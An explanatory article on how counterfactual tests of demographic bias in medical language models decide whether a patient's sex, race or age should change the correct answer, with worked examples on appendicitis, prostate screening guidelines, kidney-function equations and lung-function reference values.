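# When patient demographics should change a medical answer, and how tests of bias in medical AI decide

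## What it means for a demographic detail to affect the correct answer

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions for patients and doctors. To check whether a model treats some groups of patients worse than others, researchers give it a patient's case and a question, then change the patient's sex, race or income and ask again. A different answer may indicate discrimination, but sometimes it is medically appropriate, because some diagnoses and treatments depend on the patient's demographics. Anyone who builds such a test therefore has to decide, for each case, whether the demographic change should affect the answer.

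### How the test works

These tests use clinical vignettes, which are short written patient cases followed by a question about diagnosis, tests or treatment. A typical one appears in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. A 57-year-old man has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months. His right forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak, while his right leg is stiff. Some of his relatives have had muscle problems. The candidate must choose what is most likely associated with the cause. The correct answer is a mutation in the SOD1 gene, which occurs in some inherited cases of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

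Now replace "man" with "woman" and adjust the pronouns. The result is a counterfactual pair: two versions of a vignette that differ only in a stated patient attribute. If a model chooses the SOD1 mutation for the man and "viral infection" for the woman, that change is an answer flip. The principle behind the comparison appears in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage in emergency departments: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Fayyaz, Poulain and Beheshti (2024), in *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Unfair Patterns in Medical LLMs*, write it as an equation:

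P(Ŷ with A = a | X = x) = P(Ŷ with A = a′ | X = x)

Here A is the attribute, a and a′ are two of its values, X is everything else in the vignette, and Ŷ is the model's answer. The equation compares probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same question. For the same reason, careful researchers add a noise control, in which they repeat the question unchanged or with a meaningless edit.

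The correct answer does not appear in this equation. A flip counts against the model only if the correct answer is the same for both patients, and the test builder has to establish that separately. It appears to be the same for the ALS pair. ALS is somewhat more common in men, but no other option explains a wasted arm together with a stiff leg. Another sample question from Jin and colleagues is harder. A 27-year-old man has pain on urination after unprotected sex, and the right answer is infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The examination notes mention the penis, so changing only the word "male" makes the case contradictory, and the textbook passage that supports the answer is about male patients. Chlamydia would probably still be the best of the four options for a woman, since the others are lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, but someone with medical knowledge has to make that judgement.

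Many researchers do not distinguish medically justified differences from bias. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), a test that changes only the patient's pronouns, explicitly assumes that "reasoning should remain stable under pronoun counterfactuals." In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, 22 of which found bias. They defined demographic bias as systematic variation in a model's outputs by characteristics such as gender, race or age, with no exception for variation that medicine would justify. This hardly matters for some of the studies, such as one on recommendation letters. But for studies of diagnosis and treatment, the count alone cannot show how many of the differences were wrong.

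This problem came up earlier in software that flags toxic comments. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) noted that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". They called such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and proposed requiring the same output for both versions only when the correct answer is the same. In medicine, the clearest examples involve pregnancy and prostate cancer. A vignette and its question are demographics-independent when the correct answer is the same whatever the patient's stated demographics. A relevance filter is a human or automatic procedure that removes items that are not demographics-independent.

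### Marginal and conditional independence

A pair is fair if the patient's attribute adds nothing to the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory values in the vignette. This is conditional independence, P(Y|X,A) = P(Y|X), which means that once a doctor knows the findings X, learning the attribute A doesn't change the probability of the outcome Y. Fayyaz and colleagues state a slightly different assumption. They write that their equation generally assumes the attribute to be independent of the health outcome, P(Y|A) = P(Y). This is marginal independence, which means that the condition is equally common in all groups, and it doesn't take the findings into account.

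A definitive biopsy result in a vignette makes the patient's demographic group irrelevant, even if the disease is far more common in that group. Conversely, demographics can change the answer even when the disease is equally common in both groups. Suppose a disease affects 1% of men and 1% of women, and 90% of patients of either sex have a certain symptom. Among healthy people, 1% of men and 30% of women have the symptom. The symptom then raises the probability of disease to about 48% in a man but only about 3% in a woman. A test builder who looked only at prevalence would wrongly classify this vignette as demographics-independent.

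Conditional independence is stricter than the test needs. The demographic detail only has to leave the best answer unchanged. Most tests of this kind ask the model to choose an answer, and a choice can stay the same even when the underlying probability changes.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far the probability moves. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the form that suits clinical reasoning:

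odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of not having it. Before any findings are known, the disease's probability is the base rate, or how common it is in the group. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the findings occur in people with the disease as in people without it.

Suppose a disease has a base rate of 0.3% in one group and 0.1% in another, and the findings have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in both. The odds of disease in the more affected group are 0.003/0.997 × 1,000, or about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. In the less affected group they are 0.001/0.999 × 1,000, or about 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Other likelihood ratios give the following probabilities.

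| Likelihood ratio of the findings | Base rate 0.3% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 23% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 91% |

Suppose the question asks for the most likely diagnosis. At a ratio of 10,000, the disease is the best answer for both patients, and at 10 it is very unlikely in both. At 1,000, it is clearly the most likely diagnosis for one patient but has only about an even chance in the other, for whom a rival diagnosis may be just as good an answer. Only the evidence in the vignette differs between rows, since the disease and its base rates stay the same. Whether a demographic detail is relevant therefore depends on that evidence as well as on the disease, so a filter based on a list of diseases will mark some irrelevant details as relevant and some relevant ones as irrelevant.

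The odds in the more affected group stay about three times as high in every row. Strong findings make the difference between the groups too small to change the choice, but they never cancel the base rate, so conditional independence fails even in the last row, where the probabilities are 97% and 91%. The gap is widest, at about 27 percentage points, when the ratio is near 580 and the case is most uncertain. Exam questions are designed to have one clearly right option, so most of them probably fall near the end of the table with the strongest findings, though real consultations often don't.

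In Habibzadeh's example, the attribute is age. An 80-year-old man and a 25-year-old man both have a mildly raised result on the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which carries a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the base rate is 80% for the older man and 0.5% for the younger, the result raises their probabilities of cancer to about 98% and just under 5%, so any sensible next step would differ between them.

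The best answer to a question about treatment also depends on the treatment's benefits and harms. *The threshold model revisited* explains Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. That point is H/(H + B), where B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is its harm to one who does not. A treatment that helps the sick four times as much as it harms the healthy has a threshold of 20%, so the patients at 75% and 50% should both receive it. If the harm is one and a half times the benefit, the threshold is 60% and only the patient at 75% should. An attribute can also change the threshold, as pregnancy does when a drug endangers the fetus. Two patients with the same diagnosis may then need different prescriptions, so a test builder has to check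 what each question asks as well as which disease it involves.

Still, a true group difference often does not change the best answer. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) covers 47 models that answered medical questions under instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Models added a demographic detail that was not in the question in 0.7% of responses without those instructions and 33.1% with them. Of these additions, 68% were correct epidemiology that did not affect the answer. In 2.4% of responses, the addition changed the answer, almost always for the worse. The answer keys did not account for details missing from the question, so these figures cannot show how often a stated detail should change the answer.

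### Two opposite errors

A test builder who misjudges whether a demographic detail is relevant can count a justified difference in answers as bias. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) ran this risk in *Beyond Accuracy* by using 150 MedQA questions without filtering them for relevance. They put each of six patient descriptions (male or female; White, Black or Hispanic) before every question and compared six models' answers with their answers to the original text. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). They acknowledge that a change is not automatically unfair, since demographics may be clinically relevant, but argue that each change is a useful signal for review because the clinical facts stayed the same. However, the table above shows that the best answer can change with demographics even when the clinical findings do not.

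Their procedure had other problems, which they report. Where the software did not recognise an age in the original text, it inserted 45 years. One case concerned a 25-year-old woman with double vision, and the version for a white man introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described the same young woman. The model changed its answer, and an automated judge recorded a stereotype. The original answer appears to have been multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women and usually starts in young adulthood. The flip could reflect prejudice, reasonable epidemiology or a garbled sentence, and the data can't show which. Some flips may also be random, because the models ran at a setting that allows answers to vary between repeats. The 20.3% is best read as an upper limit on the flips that demographic bias caused in this sample, and the true number may be much lower.

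Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took more care in *Sense and Sensitivity*, a study of triage decisions about whether a patient can stay at home, needs a visit, or needs a test or referral. They used a keyword list to drop cases with gender-relevant content before changing or removing the patient's gender. They also asked physicians to judge both the original and the altered cases, and repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. This is a practical version of the "unchanged best answer" condition. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points, while the five models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points. These averages combine gender changes with changes in the patient's tone, so they do not measure gender bias alone. Selecting cases by whether the physicians' recommendation stayed the same also makes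 the physicians look more consistent. Even so, it is much harder to explain the models' losses as medically justified changes in their answers.

The opposite error is to reward a model for ignoring a fact that matters. A model that ignores the patient's sex will pass every counterfactual pair that changes it, including pairs where its answer should change. Garg and colleagues describe a method called blindness, which replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. It guarantees a perfect result on their fairness measure, but it necessarily treats the two versions in an asymmetric pair as equal.

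Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, put a number on the cost. They consider models whose internal representation of a case has the same distribution in every group. Such a model must give positive predictions at the same rate in each group, even if the disease is more common in one of them. Its error rates in two groups must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence:

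e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, and all of that error may fall on one group. In an experiment on Adult, a census data set for predicting income, forcing this kind of invariance cut the model's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.89 to 0.79. It also widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.40. Parikh and colleagues also examine a milder requirement, that the representation match only among people with the same true outcome. This resembles conditional independence but differs because it holds the outcome Y fixed, while a doctor reading a vignette knows only the findings X.

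When a test rewards a model for ignoring a relevant demographic detail, the error is probably harder to notice than when it wrongly accuses a model of bias. A clinician can inspect the changed answer behind a false accusation, but a model that wrongly ignores the patient's sex gives two identical answers and gets a good score.

### Why so many tests use MedQA

Many tests of this kind draw their vignettes from MedQA. Jin and colleagues collected its questions from freely available online copies of real and mock medical exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Each has four options and one correct answer. The best system they tested in 2020 scored 36.7%. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran 14 models on the full test set. The models scored from 67.5% to 94.7%, all above the human pass mark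 of 60%.

MedQA is no longer much of a challenge for the strongest models, but it remains convenient for bias tests. It is free, and many of its questions open with the patient's age and sex, which software can find and replace. A program can then mark the answers against the key without a doctor. However, the key applies to the patient the exam writers described, and nobody certified it for the altered one. Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, and in some cases that option could be the right answer for the altered patient.

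*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes MedQA as a "cornerstone benchmark", lists missing information, wrong labels and ambiguous wording among the questions' flaws. When a question is ambiguous, a model may have little reason to prefer one option, so any small edit can change its answer. A model that has memorised a question may instead repeat the answer it learned, whatever sex or race the test builder gives the patient, and so appear less biased than it would on a case it had never seen. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models could reconstruct about one exam question in four, across MedQA and two similar sets, from the answer options alone. They treat this as a rough proxy for memorisation, since distinctive options can be enough to infer the question.

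## Pregnancy and prostate cancer: when sex decides the answer

Pregnancy and prostate cancer are diagnosis-specific exceptions, meaning conditions or decisions for which a demographic attribute changes the correct answer. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, advise test makers to leave male patients out of vignettes about pregnancy complications, because men cannot have them. Sex also changes answers in less obvious ways, and for some patients the sex on the medical record does not reliably indicate their anatomy.

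### Four ways sex can change an answer

Sex most clearly decides the answer when the question depends on anatomy. If the right answer to a vignette is a prostate biopsy, changing "man" to "woman" usually leaves a question with no right answer. The same happens when the patient in a question about labour or a miscarriage is changed to a man.

Sex can also change what the doctor should do next without changing the diagnosis. A woman of childbearing age normally has a pregnancy test before a CT scan of the abdomen, because the scan would expose a fetus to radiation. If she is pregnant, the American College of Radiology's guidance on pain in the lower right abdomen favours ultrasound or MRI.

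Some cutoffs and doses differ by sex. The World Health Organization defines anaemia as a haemoglobin level below 13 grams per decilitre in men and below 12 in women who are not pregnant. A result of 12.5 is therefore normal for a woman, but in an older man it should prompt a search for hidden bleeding. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg, because women clear the drug more slowly. Greenblatt, Harmatz and Roth disputed the need for this reduction in 2019, so the dose on the label may not be settled.

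The same symptoms can make a disease more or less likely depending on the patient's sex. The RIFT Study Group (2020) followed patients with suspected appendicitis in 154 British hospitals. Among those who had surgery, the surgeon removed a normal appendix from 28% of the women and 12% of the men, probably because several conditions of the ovaries and fallopian tubes resemble appendicitis.

### One patient with abdominal pain, several questions

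A 25-year-old has pain that began around the navel and moved to the lower right abdomen, with nausea, a mild fever and tenderness over the appendix. Whether the patient's sex matters depends on the question asked about the case.

| Question | Male patient | Female patient |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis, with these typical findings | Appendicitis | Appendicitis |
| Most likely diagnosis, if the only finding is vague pain | Appendicitis is a leading candidate | An ovarian cyst, a twisted ovary or an ectopic pregnancy may be as likely |
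| Best next step | Imaging | Pregnancy test, then imaging |
| Treatment of confirmed appendicitis, with pregnancy ruled out | Usually removal of the appendix | Usually removal of the appendix |

With typical findings, demographics change the answer to the question about the next step, but not to the first or last question. If the female version states that a pregnancy test was negative, the next step becomes imaging for both patients. The test builder then has to delete that sentence from the male version, which would otherwise report a pregnancy test for a man. If a pregnancy test is not among the answer options, the best remaining option may well be the same for both patients.

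A patient's sex can even change the diagnosis when the findings are less clear. Doctors sometimes use the Adult Appendicitis Score, which Sammalkorpi, Mentula and Leppäniemi published in 2014. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen adds three points for a man but only one for a woman under 50, because it is weaker evidence of appendicitis in her. A total of 16 or more indicates a high probability of appendicitis. If a young man with this tenderness scores 16, a young woman with the same findings scores 14, which puts her in the intermediate group, where the doctor should order imaging before deciding on surgery. A model that recommended surgery for him and a scan for her would be applying the score correctly.

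Poulain and colleagues give the treatment of appendicitis as an example of an outcome for which sex and race are neutral. That holds for the last row of the table, but not for every question about a patient with appendicitis. The researchers asked four models whether each of ten patients needed advanced imaging, changing the patients' sex and race. For one model, Llama 3-OpenBioLLM, the probability of recommending imaging differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on six of the ten questions, and by as much as 35 points. Some of that may be prejudice, but some may be sensible hesitation over a CT scan for a patient who could be pregnant. Because the paper reports sex and race together, readers can't tell from the totals how much is justified. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between groups across the ten questions as a whole.

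Their method for making models fairer relies on the same assumption. A "teacher" model first answers a question that contains no demographic details. The model being trained then gives two answers to the same question with a sex and a race added, and learns to prefer the one closer in meaning to the teacher's. Suppose the question is what to do next for the 25-year-old above. A teacher that is not given the patient's sex may recommend going straight to a CT scan. If the patient is a woman, an answer that adds a pregnancy test would be further from the teacher's and would tend to be rejected, so the training could remove a correct precaution. Poulain and colleagues do say that someone must first check the questions for justified differences, which for this patient means considering what is being asked as well as the disease.

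### When the record gives the wrong anatomy

All of this assumes that a doctor can infer which organs a patient has from the word "male" or "female". In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Stroumsa and colleagues (2019) described a case in which that inference failed. A 32-year-old man, listed as male in his record, came to an emergency department with severe lower abdominal pain. He told the triage nurse that he was transgender and that a home pregnancy test had been positive that morning. The nurse ordered a pregnancy test but judged the case non-urgent, attributing his condition to high blood pressure, for which he had stopped taking medication. Several hours later, a doctor examined him and found that he was in labour and that the umbilical cord had slipped out ahead of the baby, which can cut off its oxygen. The baby was stillborn.

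Stroumsa and colleagues argue that a woman with the same symptoms would almost certainly have received urgent attention for a problem with her pregnancy. In effect, they describe a real-life counterfactual pair. The correct answer was the same under either label, because the patient had a uterus and a positive pregnancy test, but the staff's response probably differed. Earlier treatment might have saved the baby, though nobody can know.

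The advice to exclude males from questions about pregnancy holds if "male" means a patient without a uterus, but vignettes and medical records often use the word for the patient's gender or legal sex. A test maker who removes every vignette about a pregnant man, by hand or with an automatic block, also removes those that would reveal the error Stroumsa and colleagues describe.

Still, very few patients recorded as male can become pregnant, so when a vignette about a man with abdominal pain gives no hint that he can, a model can reasonably assume he cannot and leave out the pregnancy test. A doctor can also ask which organs the patient has. This takes seconds, so it is worth doing even when the probability is far too low to justify a scan. For a bias test, the practical solution is to state the patient's anatomy in the vignette whenever the answer depends on it.

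Surgeons who construct a vagina for a transgender woman normally leave her prostate in place, so a patient recorded as female may still develop prostate cancer. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline for transgender patients recommends routine cancer screening for all the tissues a person has, whatever their recorded sex.

Hormone treatment also changes how to read the PSA blood test. Oestrogen and drugs that suppress testosterone lower PSA, so a cancer can be present at a level that would look reassuring in other patients. The primary-care guidelines of the University of California, San Francisco (2016) suggest that doctors consider an upper limit of 1.0 nanogram per millilitre for transgender women with low testosterone. Even this may be too high, because Nik-Ahd and colleagues (2024) found a median of 0.02 in 210 transgender women taking oestrogen, with 95% at or below 0.6. A result of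 2.0 would fall below the American Cancer Society's threshold of 3.0 for men aged 45 to 69, but it should worry the doctor of a transgender woman on oestrogen. A vignette therefore needs to state that the patient has a prostate and takes oestrogen, since "male" or "female" alone would not convey this.

### Who should have a PSA test

Only people with a prostate can get prostate cancer, and among them age, family history and Black ancestry affect advice about screening, which means testing people who have no symptoms. According to the American Cancer Society, Black men in the United States have a 67% higher incidence of prostate cancer than White men and twice the death rate. *Age-specific racial disparities in the incidence of fatal prostate cancer* attributes the excess of fatal cancers in younger Black men mainly to more of them getting the disease, and much less to their chance of dying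 once they have it. This supports screening Black men earlier, because their base rate becomes high enough to justify a test at a younger age.

*Using secure WhatsApp-based digital recruitment as an intervention in prostate cancer research*, however, cites recent evidence that Black men without prostate cancer have higher PSA levels than other men. If that is right, a raised result is weaker evidence of cancer in a Black man, and more testing could lead to more unnecessary biopsies. By the odds formula in the previous section, a fall in the likelihood ratio from 10 to 6 would cancel out a 67% higher base rate, because 1.67 × 6 is about 10. These likelihood ratios are only illustrative, but they show that higher incidence alone does not determine how to read a result.

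The main guideline bodies have reached different conclusions. Since 2010, the American Cancer Society had told most men to discuss the PSA test with a doctor. On 12 November it changed its advice and now recommends screening directly, with earlier and more frequent tests for Black men and men with a strong family history (American Cancer Society, 2026). It defines a strong family history as a father, brother or son diagnosed before 65, or more than one diagnosed at any age. In *New guideline urges routine prostate cancer screening for middle-aged men*, Neergaard (2026) explains that widespread testing in the past led to overtreatment of slow-growing tumours, and that doctors can now reduce this harm by repeating the PSA test after a high result or adding an MRI scan before a biopsy.

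The US Preventive Services Task Force is an independent panel whose recommendations determine which preventive care patients receive for free. Its current advice on prostate cancer, the *Final Recommendation Statement* (2018), makes screening an individual decision for men aged 55 to 69. The panel asks doctors to tell African American patients and men with a family history about their higher risk, but sets no separate screening schedule for them.

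In February 2026, the American Urological Association announced an amended version of its guideline on the early detection of prostate cancer (*AUA Announces Updates to the Early Detection of Prostate Cancer Guideline*, 2026). Clarke (2026) summarises the urological advice as a first PSA test at 45 to 50, or at 40 to 45 for men at higher risk, after the doctor and patient have discussed the test.

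Britain has taken a much narrower approach. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in the four UK countries, decided against screening all men, as recorded in its *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026). It recommended a programme only for men who have both a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. According to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men* (2026), the government has accepted this for England and expects to start in 2027.

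| Body | Men at average risk | Black men | Men with a family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Cancer Society | Every 2 years, ages 50–69 | Every year, ages 45–69 | Ages 45–69: every year if the history is strong, every 2 years if one close relative was diagnosed at 65 or older |
| American Urological Association | First test at 45–50, then every 2–4 years at 50–69 | First test at 40–45 | First test at 40–45 if the history is strong |
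| USPSTF | Individual decision, ages 55–69 | Same ages, after hearing of the higher risk | Same ages, after hearing of the higher risk |
| UK National Screening Committee | No programme | No separate programme | Every 2 years, ages 45–61, only with a harmful BRCA2 variant |

A counterfactual pair might have a healthy 47-year-old man with no family history ask whether he should have a PSA test, and change his race from White to Black. Under the American Cancer Society's advice, the correct answer changes from "not until 50" to "yes, every year". Race doesn't change the answer under the other guidelines. The urologists consider both men old enough for a first test, while neither man has reached the USPSTF's age range and the British committee would not invite either. If both men are 42, the urologists would offer the Black man a test and ask the White man to wait, while the American Cancer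 Society would start neither. The same change in answer can therefore be correct or biased depending on the guideline behind the answer key, so a test maker should state which guideline the key follows, and its date. A key from early November 2026 would already be out of date for the American Cancer Society.

These bodies disagree partly about what counts as sufficient evidence. The ASCO Post's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Seeks Comments on Draft Recommendation Statement* reports that the American panel, in its 2017 draft, judged the benefits and harms of screening to be closely balanced at ages 55 to 69 and had too little evidence about Black men to advise them separately. The American Cancer Society was willing to act on a combination of trials, other studies and a computer model it commissioned. *Prostate Cancer Foundation Screening Guidelines for Black Men in the United States*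 goes further. It recommends that Black men who choose screening have a first test at 40 to 45 and strongly consider testing every year after that, depending on the result and their health. It estimates that starting at this age and continuing to 70 could cut deaths from prostate cancer among Black men by about 30% without a substantial increase in overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

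The British committee also used a model, but it asked a broader question. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate cancer screening evidence review 2025 coversheet* (2025) describes a study of cost-effectiveness as well as clinical benefit. A body that advises on a public programme has to consider what else the money could buy. The charity Prostate Cancer Research, in its *Screening Update*, objects that the decision leaves out most men at raised risk, including Black men, and does not reflect current evidence. In August, the committee confirmed in *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026) that the model stays under review.

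Experts also disagree about whether race is a good way to choose whom to test. In their editorial *The new American Cancer Society prostate cancer screening guideline*, Carlsson and Cooperberg (2026) favour offering nearly every healthy man a first PSA test at around 45 to 50 and using the result to decide how often to repeat it. They argue that this first result predicts lifetime risk far better than race, genetics or family history. In a long-running Swedish study, nearly 75% of men aged 45 to 49 had a PSA below 1.0, and their risk of cancer that had spread within 15 years was only 0.09%. Men in the top tenth, with a PSA of about 1.6 or above, accounted for 44% of later deaths from prostate cancer.

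The American Cancer Society considered this approach but declined to recommend it, citing insufficient evidence that it would reduce deaths more than regular screening. Carlsson and Cooperberg reply that sparing low-risk men needless tests is a benefit in itself. Both report fees from companies in the field, including makers of prostate cancer tests, though they argue mostly for less frequent testing. If they are right, race matters mainly before the first result. A vignette that gives a 47-year-old's PSA as 0.6 might then have the same correct answer for a Black man and a White man, even though the American Cancer Society's schedule would still differ for the two. Race would be a proxy for a risk that a blood test measures better, which is also a common objection to race adjustments in clinical formulas.

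The American Cancer Society's position is the newest, but it may not be the one most doctors follow. Carlsson and Cooperberg cite survey evidence that the USPSTF influences physicians' practice by far the most. In a small survey reported in *Patient and Physician Perceptions of Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing Among Black Individuals*, 25 of 31 primary care practitioners knew the USPSTF's 2018 recommendations. Carlsson and Cooperberg expect the panel to finish updating them soon, but it may take longer. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) reported in September that the panel had not met for a year. Some experts also doubt that the American Cancer Society's change will work as intended. The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026) warns that many people will notice the endorsement and overlook its limits. For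 now, a test maker who wants an answer key that most specialists would accept should probably avoid questions about PSA screening of men in their forties, or accept more than one answer.

### Breast cancer in men

The British programme counts a family history of breast cancer because harmful BRCA2 variants raise the risk of prostate cancer and of breast cancer in both sexes. About one in a hundred breast cancers occurs in a man, so being male makes the disease much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

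Sex decides who gets routine screening for breast cancer. Middle-aged women have regular mammograms, but men at average risk do not, because nearly all of those men would be tested for nothing. Sex does not decide the answer for a 60-year-old with a hard, painless lump under the nipple and a bloody discharge. Harmless growth of breast tissue causes far more lumps in men than cancer does, but these findings are suspicious enough that a patient of either sex needs imaging and probably a biopsy. If the biopsy shows cancer, the diagnosis is the same for both.

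A test maker who lists breast cancer as a women's disease would discard this pair along with the ones about mammograms. The test would then miss a model that recommends a biopsy for the woman but only reassurance for the man.

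## Kidney function, lung function and skin cancer: when race is used

Until 2021, US laboratories routinely reported better kidney function for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same blood result, because the recommended formula adjusted for the patient's recorded race. Doing this today would be an error, so a bias test's answer key can go out of date, as with prostate screening. Doctors still use race or ancestry for some other decisions, and disagree about several of them.

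### One blood result, different estimates of kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it means injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. In 2009, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published this equation for the estimate, or eGFR:

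eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The last term raises the estimate by 15.9% for a Black patient. In 2021 the group fitted the equation again without race, which changed the other numbers slightly. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the result:

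eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, Scr/κ is 1.4/0.9, or 1.56, so the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect. The 2009 equation gives 141 × 0.586 × 0.680, or about 56, if he is White, and multiplies this by 1.159 to give about 65 if he is Black. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.588 × 0.710, or about 59, whatever his race.

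| Patient aged 55 | 2009 equation, not Black | 2009 equation, Black | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, creatinine 1.4 | 56 | 65 | 59 |
| Man, creatinine 3.6 | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| Woman, creatinine 1.4 | 42 | 49 | 44 |

An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months means chronic kidney disease. Under the 2009 equation, the White man in the first row has the disease if his result persists, but the Black man does not. Under the 2021 equation, both men have it if their results persist. If a vignette asked for the diagnosis, giving these two men different answers would have been correct in 2020 and wrong in 2022.

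In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney once their eGFR is 20 or below. In the second row, the old equation would have let the White man start before the Black man, even though their blood results were the same. Since 2023, the US transplant network has required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the race adjustment delayed.

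Both equations also use sex. Women have less muscle on average, so the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman. With a creatinine of 1.4, the 2021 equation gives 59 for the man and 44 for the woman, which puts her at a more advanced stage of disease. A test builder who uses this vignette can therefore change the patient's race but not their sex.

### Why US laboratories dropped the adjustment

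In the studies behind the 2009 equation, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Many doctors attributed this to greater muscle mass, on weak evidence. Critics objected that race is a social category, and that a single multiplier could not account for the variety of ancestry and build among people recorded as Black. They also argued that the higher GFR estimates could delay specialist care for a group that already has a higher rate of kidney failure.

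In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the adjustment. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing the alternatives on six criteria. One was accuracy against measured GFR, and others included the consequences for care and how well each approach served patients. The task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately.

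Accuracy alone would not have settled whether the equations should include race. CKD-EPI tested them on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of whom were Black. The table gives the median error for Black and non-Black participants.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
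| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

For Black participants, switching from the 2009 equation to the 2021 creatinine equation reversed the direction of the typical error but left its size about the same. The new equation is more likely to suggest kidney disease in Black people who don't have it and less likely to miss it in those who do. For everyone else, the typical error grew. In a national health survey, the new equation raised the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% and lowered the estimated share of other adults with the disease from 11.7% to 10.3%.

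According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without a separate value for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. European laboratories would therefore give the Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 an estimate of 56. This approach, shown in the second row of the table, has the largest typical error for Black patients. An answer key for a kidney vignette needs to include a country as well as a date.

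### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, and how fast. The doctor compares the result with the value expected for someone of the same height, age and sex. For decades, the expected value also depended on race and was lower for Black patients, often by 10 to 15%.

Suppose a White man is expected to breathe out 4.5 litres, and a Black man of the same age and height 15% less, or about 3.8 litres. If each breathes out 3.5 litres, the White man reaches 78% of his expected volume and the Black man 92%. With the traditional cutoff of 80%, only the White man's result is abnormal. The American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023 that laboratories use a single set of expected values averaged across populations. If that made the expected volume 4.2 litres for both men, each would reach 83% and neither result would be abnormal.

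The objection to the old values is that if pollution or poverty has damaged the lungs of many people in a group, comparing a patient with that group's average hides the damage. But the new values can also take a diagnosis away from a White patient, as in this example. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated that with the change, the number of people classified as having reduced lung volume would rise by 141% among Black Americans and fall by 69% among White Americans. The old and new values predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so the case for the change again depends on more than accuracy.

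### What race stands in for

Race is a substitute for another factor in all of these decisions. Whether doctors should use race depends largely on what that factor is and whether they can measure it instead.

| Decision | What race or ancestry stands in for | A more direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating kidney function from creatinine | Whatever raises average creatinine in Black Americans, which researchers have not fully explained | Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, or GFR itself |
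| Setting the expected lung volume | Body proportions, and the lasting effects of pollution, smoke and poverty | Sitting height for body proportions, but no reliable test for the rest |
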